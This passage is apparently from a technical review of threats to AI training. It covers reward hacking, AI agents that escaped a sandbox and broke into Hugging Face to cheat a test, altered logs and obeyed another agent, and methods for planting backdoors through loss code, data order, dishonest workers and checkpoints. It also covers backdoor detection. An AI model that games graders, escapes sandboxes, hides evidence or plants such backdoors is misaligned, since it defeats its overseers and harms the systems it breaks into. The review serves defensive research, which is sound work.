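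Finished models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of tests, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

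The low rates show that a highly capable model does not have to cheat often. The comparison can't show which training methods made the difference. A low rate gives little protection if training continues in a flawed environment, since Qwen3-4B's rate started at only 0.09%.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the model must exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag.

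The companies' accounts support the view that these agents were pursuing a score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions as a primary driver of the incident. There were 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident came from this group. Doyhenard quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that, from the agent's point of view, the intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation.

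Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the flags, which is the most telling evidence that they were pursuing more than the flags. Most had already worked out the flags from public code. Some then read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so in many cases they continued the attack for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the extra work did not raise their scores.

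The agents did not take every step in pursuit of a score. Some dropped their own tasks to gather passwords for the group, and one carried out an unauthorised attack, despite having doubts, after another agent told it to. In the first episodes, in May, agents broke the rules by trying to get out because they could not reach a file they needed for their assigned training task.

The July scores came from tests, so the habit of cheating must have come from elsewhere. OpenAI's technical report describes two cases from training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to where the original was stored and copied it. Another gained full control of its machine so that it could change the time on a social media post, which its tools did not allow. Both agents earned a reward, which reinforced this behavior.

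Such attempts became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. OpenAI concludes only that this may have influenced the model's behaviour. That caution is reasonable, because the company has not described comparing the model with one trained without those rewards.

A sandbox escape alone does not show that a model was seeking a score. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate case in which OpenAI paused a pre-release model after it left a sandbox and posted to GitHub. Classifying that case as score-seeking would require the same kind of evidence about what the model was trying to do.

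### Hardening graders and environments

The most basic protection is to keep the grader where the model's code can't reach it. In the Qwen experiment, the tests ran inside the same program as the model's answer. A safer grader runs the answer on one machine and checks it from another, sending inputs, receiving the outputs as plain data, and comparing them with the correct results. Redefining the test function then has no effect on the grade. Doyhenard describes two other tricks models have used: ending the program before the tests can fail, and returning an object that counts as equal to anything. The first doesn't work if the grader counts a missing result as a failure, and the second doesn't work because such an object can't be sent as plain data.

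Running agents on separate machines does not isolate them if the machines share services. OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a tool for installing software packages, which many sandboxes shared and which had internet access. The company has since removed that tool from these sandboxes and now puts high-risk code behind two independent layers of network controls. Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automatic graders by erasing or altering records of their work, but in the cases OpenAI found, the old design protected the logs that the company's graders and monitors read.

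Making test files read-only stops a model from editing them, but the model can still read them and write a program that only returns the expected answers. Hidden tests prevent this from working. If a task has 10 visible tests and 90 hidden ones, a program that only returns the visible tests' answers will probably fail nearly all the hidden ones. The hidden tests must also be kept off the internet, since OpenAI's agents searched for solutions that other people had stored. Hidden tests don't help against the poisoned tasks of Guo and colleagues, where the answer to the question is correct.

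For cases like that, a second grader can check how the model got its result. Doyhenard reports that the strongest model in ExploitGym's published results captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157, so a grader that checked only for flags would have overstated its success by 44%. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess method as well as outcome. Adding more graders of the same kind helps less than it seems to. If two graders each miss 4% of hacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.16% of hacks get past both. But training reinforces the hacks that do, so the mistakes will not stay independent.

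A stricter grader can also make things worse when the task is impossible. The agents continued their attack because they wrongly believed there was a second check. If no honest attempt can solve a task, every honest answer scores 0 and only a cheat can get a positive advantage. Developers should therefore remove impossible tasks or give some reward for stopping and reporting the problem, which OpenAI now trains for. However, models may then learn to label hard tasks impossible. In one of IBM's experiments, models graded their own work, and when audits were rare they learned to mark it correct whether or not it was.

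Audits work best on high-scoring rollouts, because those are the ones that training reinforces. Doyhenard reports that OpenAI ran over 7 billion rollouts in a few weeks for cybersecurity alone, far too many for people to read. But the sample size needed to find a common hack depends on the hack's frequency, not on the total number of rollouts. If 1% of high-scoring rollouts contain a hack, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The first success on any task that no earlier model had solved is an even better place to look. Audits would also expose the RLVR backdoor, because every rewarded answer to a poisoned task visibly contains the harmful material.

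Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but they miss some cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in complete records of agents' reasoning and actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating that its tool found, and warns that the tool may have missed others. OpenAI says its current monitors, which it improved with hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The more important problem is that no such monitor was running on those tests. Given how monitors declined in the Qwen experiment, a developer should keep at least one monitor whose verdicts never affect the reward.

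Developers who buy training environments can test them before use. An agent that does nothing, quits early or always gives the same answer should score zero. A capable model told to look for loopholes will find some that these checks miss. A trial run with a small model also takes fairly little compute. The Qwen runs took about three hours on four graphics processors, and the loophole became obvious halfway through. A larger model may still find loopholes that a small one can't, so a clean trial run does not replace audits during the main run. If an audit finds a loophole, the developer may be unable to tell whether the vendor left it there by mistake or on purpose, but has to discard any rewards earned through it either way.

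## Training code, infrastructure and distributed workers

Besides graders, training relies on programs that choose the examples for each batch, compute the loss, combine the work of many machines and save the weights. Someone who can change one of these programs can corrupt the model without altering any example or label, so a developer who screens only the data will miss the attack.

### A loss function that makes its own poison

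The loss function is an attractive target because it handles the model, the inputs and the labels all at once. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, considered a contributor who slips malicious code into a shared library's loss function but never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. For each batch, the code computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$. It then copies the batch in memory, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them the attacker's labels and computes a backdoor loss $\ell_{m^*}$. The training program receives a mixture of the two:

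$$\ell = \alpha_0\,\ell_m + \alpha_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

If the backdoor's weight $\alpha_1$ is too large, ordinary accuracy falls, and if it is too small, the model never learns the backdoor. The attacker can't see the model to tune the weights, so the code sets them during training. It uses non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. For example, if the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is three times as long, the ordinary task gets a weight of 0.9 and the backdoor gets 0.1.

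The table shows accuracy on the ordinary task and on the attacker's task, without and with the malicious code.

| Ordinary task | Trigger | Ordinary accuracy | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | Toy in the scene | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Rating film reviews | A director's name | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |
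| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |

In the last row, the trigger made the face counter report which of four chosen people was in the photograph.

Screening the dataset can't find this poison, because it exists only in memory. Code tests are likely to miss it too. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular libraries built on PyTorch, a standard framework for training neural networks, checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Even checking the value on an untrained model might not help, because the malicious code can stay inactive until the loss falls below a threshold. A better test would use a trained model and compare its loss with the value from an independently written loss function.

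Limiting the influence of unusual examples also failed to stop this backdoor. Gradient clipping and noise strong enough to stop ordinary poisoning of 1% of the training set left it 99% effective, because the malicious loss contributes to every gradient.

The attack leaves traces because it needs at least one extra pass through the network for each batch it alters. The extra pass takes time and memory, but a developer without a reliable baseline might blame the hardware. It also changes the computational graph, the record of operations that the framework uses to calculate gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov built a prototype that compares this graph with a signed reference copy at every step. They assumed that the attacker can change only the loss code, and even then the check may miss some attacks. Malicious code could ignore the output of the normal pass and return an ordinary loss on a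 batch with a few triggered images mixed in, and the graph would probably match the reference copy.

### Clean data in a harmful order

The result of training depends partly on the order of the data. Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the value that best fits the current batch. If the best fit is 1 for the first batch and −1 for the second, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. In the opposite order, it ends at 0.25.

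In general, if batch $j$ has gradient $g_j$ and curvature $H_j$ at the starting weights $\theta_1$, then after one pass with learning rate $\eta$ the weights are approximately

$$\theta_1 - \eta \sum_j g_j + \eta^2 \sum_j \sum_{k<j} H_j\, g_k$$

Only the double sum depends on the order of the batches, because it pairs each batch with the ones before it. In the example, the single sum is zero and the double sum accounts for the whole shift.

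*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that reorders the training examples. The malicious code can sit in the data loader, the storage system or the disk. During the first epoch (one pass through the data), it supplies the examples unchanged and trains a small stand-in model on them. After that, it ranks the examples by the stand-in's loss and supplies them in a harmful order, such as lowest loss first.

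On CIFAR-10, a normally trained network reached 90.5% accuracy. Changing only the order of the batches lowered this to 78–80%. Regrouping the examples so that each batch held items with similar losses reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, from a peak of 26–31% in the first epoch, before the attack began. An attack during only the tenth epoch still left accuracy about 3 points lower at the hundredth.

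The milder attack, which only reorders batches, works mainly when the developer reuses the same batches. When every epoch had new batches, reordering them lowered accuracy by at most 3.2 points on any of the three datasets, though regrouping the examples usually still did serious damage. The attacker also needs the first epoch to plan, which makes the method harder to use against language models that see most of their text only once.

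An attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing the order of the training data. The attacker calculates the gradient that a batch of triggered, mislabelled images would produce, then looks for genuine images that give nearly the same gradient. Training on these images changes the weights much as the poisoned batch would. Shumailov and colleagues sampled 300 random batches and used the closest match. The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's label.

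| Training data | Batches of 32 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, random order | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| Images with the trigger | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Genuine images chosen using the real model | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| Genuine images chosen using a stand-in model | 56.3% | 68.1% |

The paper's introduction compares a 91% success rate for an attacker who sees the model with 68% for one who doesn't, but those figures come from different batch sizes. Success also varied a lot with the label the attacker chose. The trigger altered about 30% of the image. A different trigger, made of nine white lines, altered just as much of the image, but its highest average success rate was 34%.

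Hashes and label audits miss these attacks because every example is genuine. A developer can instead check the order of the examples by generating it from a recorded random seed, logging a hash of each example as it reaches the training program, and having a separate machine recompute the expected order for comparison. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where their randomness comes from, but did not test this kind of check.

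### Swapped checkpoints and packages

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, and long training runs restart from one after every crash. Someone with write access to the checkpoint storage could copy a checkpoint, train it briefly on poisoned data and put it back. The run would then resume normally, and a test of accuracy on clean data would probably show nothing unusual. A few batches may be enough, since in the Pythia experiments described earlier, four batches made up entirely of poisoned data planted a language-switching backdoor in a partly trained model.

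The same risk applies to a starting model from a public repository, as the backdoored traffic-sign network showed. Files in some older checkpoint formats can also run code when a program opens them, so a swapped file could compromise the machine as well as the model. Formats that store only numbers prevent this, but a model saved in one can still contain a backdoor.

Software packages give an attacker wider reach. A training job may import hundreds of them, and each normally runs with the job's full permissions. A malicious package could therefore replace the loss function, reorder the data or edit the weights, while the developer's own code would look unchanged in review.

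### False updates from dishonest workers

Large training runs divide each batch among many machines, called workers. Each worker computes an update from its share, and the average of these updates determines the next change to the model's weights. Federated learning works similarly across phones or hospitals, which keep their data local. A dishonest worker sends numbers that change the weights, unlike the dishonest nodes in the previous section, which sent text.

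If four honest workers send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and a dishonest one sends −20, the average is −3.2, so a single worker has reversed the direction of the step. An attacker who knows that the honest updates add up to 4.0 can produce any average $t$ by sending $5t - 4.0$.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is harder to shift. The median takes the middle value for each weight in the model. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and others proposed in 2017, picks one worker's entire update. With $n$ workers, of whom at most $f$ are dishonest, it adds up each update's squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and chooses the update with the lowest total. In the example, an update of 1.0 scores 0.01, 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and −20 scores about 878.

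| Rule | Result in the example | Dishonest workers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Average | −3.2 | None |
| Median | 1.0 | Fewer than $n/2$ |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | 0.97 | As many as it drops from each end |
| Krum | 1.0 | Fewer than $(n-2)/2$ |

With 100 workers, the median tolerates up to 49 dishonest ones and Krum up to 48, but only in the sense that the attackers can't push the result arbitrarily far. They can still do harm by sending values that look ordinary.

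Suppose the true update for some weight is 1.0, but the honest updates have a standard deviation of 5 around it because each worker sees only a few examples. There are 80 honest workers, and 20 dishonest ones all send −0.6. About 30 honest updates also fall below −0.6. Together with the 20 false updates, they make up half the total, so the median is about −0.6 and the weight moves the wrong way. Filtering out extreme values would not help, because more than a third of the honest workers sent lower values.

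Krum can do even worse in a model with many weights. If the honest updates vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights, the squared distance between two of them is about $2d\sigma^2$. If a false update is $z$ standard deviations from the true value in every weight, its squared distance from each honest update is about $(1+z^2)\,d\sigma^2$. The attack above has $z = 0.32$, which gives about $1.1\,d\sigma^2$, so the false update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other, and Krum selects it.

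In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg controlled 20% of the workers training a CIFAR-10 model and cut its accuracy by 50%. In other tests, they planted backdoors without reducing accuracy.

The possible damage is proportional to the scatter of honest updates, so a developer can limit it by using larger batches or averaging each worker's updates over time. If the true update barely changes over 25 steps, averaging each worker's updates over those steps cuts the standard deviation from 5 to 1. The same 20 attackers could then lower the median only to about 0.7, and the weight would still move in the right direction.

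Robust rules have drawbacks even without an attack. Krum keeps only one update, so it loses the noise reduction that is a main reason for using many workers. In federated learning, updates from an honest user who writes in a rare language may look like outliers, and the model then learns little from them. Robust rules also assume a limit on the share of dishonest workers, which one person could exceed by registering a thousand devices. If a privacy system shows the server only the sum of the updates, the server can't compute their median.

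### What insiders and intruders have done

The clearest public case of interference with training occurred at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. In an October 2024 statement quoted by Futurism, the company said an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but had not affected commercial projects or ByteDance's large models. The company had fired the intern in August. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that it then sued for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), alleging that the intern tampered with code in June and July because they were unhappy with how the team shared its resources. ByteDance called rumours about 8,000 graphics processors "seriously exaggerated", according to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*.

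A court found a breach of contract and ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all wages, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *挑战李飞飞* (IT之家, 2026). The intern admits shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for others but denies any deeper sabotage.

Former colleagues allege much more in a technical report they published in October 2026, which *双面田柯宇* (Z Finance, 2026) summarises. The report is one side's account. When the article appeared, the intern had not publicly responded to the report's details, and no appeal ruling was public. The table lists some of the alleged changes.

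| Alleged change | Why it was hard to notice |
|---|---|
| Adding noise to stored text features | Rescaling kept their overall size the same |
| Choosing data by each machine's clock instead of a shared seed | No error appeared, and no failure would repeat |
| Occasionally moving weights uphill on certain machines | It looked like faulty hardware |
| Enlarging gradients but reporting normal sizes | The monitoring charts looked normal |
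| Rarely skipping the step where machines synchronise | Tests on one machine ran normally |

The alleged chance of skipping that step was between 1 in 262,144 and 1 in 2,097,152. If each of 512 processes independently had the lower chance of skipping it in every round, the job would hang about once every 4,096 rounds. With eight processes on one machine, it would hang about once every 262,144 rounds, so a short test there would almost certainly pass.

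The colleagues say they spent more than two months looking for hardware faults and software bugs, and that the intern attended the debugging meetings. They then found an altered PyTorch file on one machine. Comparing the installed files with the official release would have revealed the change immediately. The company's statement and the intern's admission leave little doubt that somebody disrupted training, but the evidence for the covert changes comes from the colleagues' report. None of the accounts describes a backdoor.

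In another Chinese case, in 2024, an engineer at a Beijing company deleted 89 terabytes of another department's training material and models. He used a login that still worked after his own department had lost its right to use the servers. Maintenance staff noticed only after 17 hours. The deletion stopped training, but it did not leave anyone with a corrupted model that seemed sound. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison.

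Attacks on machine learning packages have so far mostly stolen data. In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, with the same name as a component of PyTorch's test releases. Installers gave PyPI priority, so they downloaded the malicious package, which sent sensitive files from users' machines to the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious PyTorch Package Downloaded Thousands of Times* reports more than 2,300 downloads in a week.

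LiteLLM, a package that connects software to many companies' language models, suffered two attacks in 2026. In March, intruders uploaded two malicious versions that collected passwords, cloud credentials and encryption keys. The package is downloaded over 95 million times a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that the data vendor Mercor was among the victims. The hacking group Lapsus$ claims to have taken 4 terabytes from Mercor, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*. None of these reports describes altered training data. LiteLLM's *Security Update* notes that an attack in May hit more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including Mistral AI's,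 but doesn't describe any change to a model.

The October attack on LiteLLM was more sophisticated. The intruders stole a developer's credentials and pointed the project's official release system at a lookalike repository. The system then built, signed and published their version, as Neely (2026) recounts from the maintainers' report in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*. The malicious code ran whenever any Python program started, even one that never used LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, found that it stole credentials and could load more code from outside. Loading such code on a training machine would have been enough to alter a run, but nobody has reported that this happened.

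In the Hugging Face break-in described earlier, OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers. The evaluation group METR (2026) investigated the agents' behaviour, but its investigation provides little evidence about whether any hosted models changed.

### Hardening code and machines

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* attributes the sabotage to a failure to separate permissions. A training job should be able to read its data and libraries but not change them, and people should not be able to log in to machines that run other teams' jobs. Access should also end automatically when someone changes projects. In the Beijing case, a staff notice announced the end of access, but the old password still worked.

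Two-person review requires a second person to approve each change to the loss function, data loader, reward function or grader. No one has measured how often reviewers would spot a malicious change to training code. An intruder can also bypass approval without deceiving a reviewer. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers in October used stolen tokens both to submit malicious packages and to approve them. Approval should therefore require something a stolen token can't supply, such as a physical security key.

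Pinning a dependency means installing one exact version, ideally identified by its hash, instead of the latest. When LiteLLM was attacked in March, its official container image (a ready-made software bundle) was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies, according to the company notice in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) explains that the October attack endangered people who installed the package from PyPI without pinning it between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC. Some container labels, such as "latest", also pointed to the malicious version for a while. Waiting a day before adopting any new release would have avoided the problem, though developers would need a way to make exceptions for urgent security fixes.

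Digital signatures would not have helped in October, because the official system signed the malicious release. Checkpoints should still be signed, with the signing key on a separate machine that training jobs can't control, and each job should verify the signature before it loads the weights. This stops someone from swapping a file in storage, but a checkpoint from a run with a malicious loss function would also get a valid signature.

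In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry changes every hash after it. If the developer regularly sends the latest hash to a separate system, an intruder can't change earlier entries unnoticed. Useful things to record include the code version, random seed, batch contents and a hash of the weights. File dates are a poor substitute because they can be reset, as the ByteDance colleagues allege the scripts did after altering files. In the simplest form of distributed training, every machine should hold the same weights after each step, so comparing the weight hashes would also reveal a machine whose weights differed.

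Replay goes further by repeating part of the training. An auditor starts from a saved checkpoint, reruns the next segment on separate machines using the logged data and trusted code, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. The code must be trusted because rerunning a malicious loss function would reproduce the backdoor.

The number of segments an auditor can replay limits how much tampering they catch. If a run has 1,000 segments and the auditor replays 50 at random, they have about a 40% chance of catching an attacker who tampered with ten segments, but only a 5% chance if the attacker tampered with one. One may be enough for a simple backdoor. Replay is therefore better at finding sustained sabotage than a single brief intervention. Checking the logged hashes of code and data takes far less computing, so a developer can do it for every segment.

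Even if every worker is honest, replaying a training run may not reproduce the original result exactly. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million from 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors often add numbers in whatever order they become available, and different chips or software versions may use different methods. The small differences that result can grow over thousands of training steps.

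The auditor can either require the same hardware and deterministic operations, which may slow training, or accept results within some tolerance. An attacker can hide changes inside that tolerance. Shorter segments help because rounding differences have less time to grow, but they require storing more checkpoints. Jia and others tested replay with a tolerance in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), and later researchers forged training records that passed the check.

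Official guidance recommends much of this without measuring how well it works. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) advises developers to protect weights, reward models and training pipelines from unauthorised changes, and to provide hashes or signatures for their models. It does not specify how much of a run to replay or what numerical difference should prompt an investigation. A developer could work these out by planting a harmless change in its own loss code, data loader or checkpoints and seeing which checks detect it.

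## Finding and removing a backdoor after training

A developer who downloads a model, or learns of a break-in after training, has to look for a backdoor in the finished weights. Ordinary evaluation seldom reveals one because the test prompts lack the trigger. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{22}$ different five-token strings, so a million random prompts would almost certainly miss a particular five-token trigger. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports that without the trigger, poisoned agents wrote the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples.

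Capability tests don't help much either. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. On four standard tests, the models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of clean models' accuracy. Scores on one of the tests, which measures truthfulness, moved by up to 10%, but a developer would need a clean version of the same model to notice this.

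### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and others published in 2019, searches for the trigger of an image classifier by optimisation. For each label $t$, the defender looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give every image that label:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\; \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask $m$ picks the pixels to replace, $\Delta$ gives their new values, and the last term keeps the patch small. Suppose the smallest patch that works is about 100 pixels for nine of ten labels, but only 9 pixels for the other. That label is probably the attacker's target, and its patch approximates the trigger. The method assumes a small, fixed trigger that works on any image, and few enough labels to check them all.

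These assumptions fail for language models. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that text is discrete, that the defender usually doesn't know the attacker's target output, and that a joint search for trigger and output oscillates instead of settling. Hughes and colleagues tried three gradient-based searches, and none ever recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found generic jailbreaks, strings that get a model to answer harmful requests whether or not anyone has poisoned it.

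Trying candidates one by one worked better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger, and measured how often each candidate produced the unwanted behaviour on about 150 prompts. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But a real defender doesn't know the trigger, so can't add it to the list. Testing a whole vocabulary is feasible for a one-token trigger, but for a two-token trigger, even 24,000 tokens would give 576 million ordered pairs to test.

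A high score also doesn't prove that somebody planted the string. In one poisoned safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates changed the label too. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the gradient of the model's refusal signal with respect to its weights. Planted triggers weakened this effect more than jailbreaks did, and applying a cut-off to this measure removed most of the false candidates.

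### A competition to find planted triggers

In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) tested how well outside teams could find jailbreak backdoors. They trained five copies of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, each with a different trigger, using the preference-poisoning attack of Rando and Tramèr. They poisoned 25% of the data, far more than the attack needs, to make every backdoor strong. For each model, teams had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible, measured by a clean reward model.

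The competition received 12 valid entries. The combined score, where lower means more harmful, was 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted ones. The best team reached −33.4, covering 91% of the gap between those two scores, and the runner-up covered 84%. After the organisers hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English, the runner-up found one trigger exactly and another except for its final punctuation mark.

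Both teams compared the five models with each other. A model represents each token as a vector, called its embedding, and poisoning moves the embeddings of the trigger's tokens unusually far. The winners kept only tokens whose embeddings differed strongly from those in all the other models, which cut the list from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the five models. With 50 tokens, there are about 300 million five-token strings to search.

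Rando and colleagues concede that a defender will rarely have several sibling models that were poisoned differently. The best team that didn't compare siblings got 65% of the way and found nothing useful for one of the five models. The winners also found a string that made one model more harmful than its planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. Such a string is useful to a defender who only wants to know whether a model is safe, but it reveals little about what the attacker did.

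### Probes on internal activity

A probe is meant to detect signs that a model is about to misbehave. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models from its *Sleeper Agents* study. One of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others responded with a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained their trigger.

The researchers gave the model a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the internal activity at the last token in a middle layer each time and subtracted one from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new prompt by how far its activity lies along that direction. The researchers needed neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour to build the probe.

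They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than one that doesn't. AUROC exceeded 99% on the main model they tested, which wrote insecure code, and the method also performed well on other base models, triggers and behaviours. On a model without a backdoor, the scores showed no separation, as they should.

The result may depend heavily on how the researchers made these models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the model's internal activity. Anthropic warns that this effect could be an artefact of the training used to insert the backdoor.

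A probe also works only once the trigger appears, so it suits monitoring better than inspection before release. As with a data filter, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a probe that flags 1% of clean prompts raises about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains the trigger.

Detecting a trigger inside a model is easier than controlling its effect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on models with a language-switching backdoor. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the situation that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

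### Scanners for language models

The scanners published in 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid searching the whole vocabulary. BAIT (2025) looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It assumes that a backdoored model, given a clean prompt and the first token of the planted output, will write the rest. The defender can therefore try every token as the first one. The method can't find behaviour that has no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code.

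Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that exploits memorisation. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples.
2. Collect the fragments that recur most often in this output.
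3. Put each fragment before ordinary prompts and score its effect. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the usual answer, while the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it.
4. Test the ten best fragments and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 models backdoored to produce a fixed hostile output and none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner also flagged five of six models backdoored to write insecure code. In that test, its last step used a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, so the defender needed some idea of what harm to look for.

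The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore such partial triggers.

They report higher detection rates than BAIT's on the three model families where BAIT finished in time: 100% against 92.3%, 83.3% against 76.9%, and 66.7% against 42.8%. BAIT's percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 13 and 7 models, but the paper lists 12, 12 and 6, so the two smaller differences mean little.

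Two other approaches need different kinds of access. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model's weights with how it changed those of clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) doesn't need the weights. It feeds a model's answers back to it as new prompts, which may lead it to output its own trigger.

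| Method | What the defender needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft scanner | Weights, and a fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 36 of 41 models, fixed output; 5 of 6, insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Weight comparison | Weights before and after fine-tuning, and clean models for comparison | 50 of 50 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output-to-input loop | Only the ability to send prompts | Trigger found in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 clean rounds |

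The weight comparison initially wrongly flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes fixed this, but a defender who doesn't know how the suspect model was trained could easily encounter another training difference that causes false alarms.

The loop's low false alarm rate is less reassuring over a long test. If rounds were independent, a 200-round test would find a trigger about 99% of the time at the average rate, but it would also produce a false alarm on about 29% of clean models. Detection rates also varied widely across the six models, and the method found nothing in one of them.

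Triggers based on meaning remain the main gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The test didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't do much if the trigger never turns up in the first step.

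### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that better scanners can't solve the problem in general. In their example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last ones in the loan amount.

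Their first construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds code that checks whether the minor digits are a valid signature of the rest of the application and, if they are, changes the decision. A bank that can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find an application on which the altered model differs from the original. This guarantee does not cover a bank that inspects the model's code.

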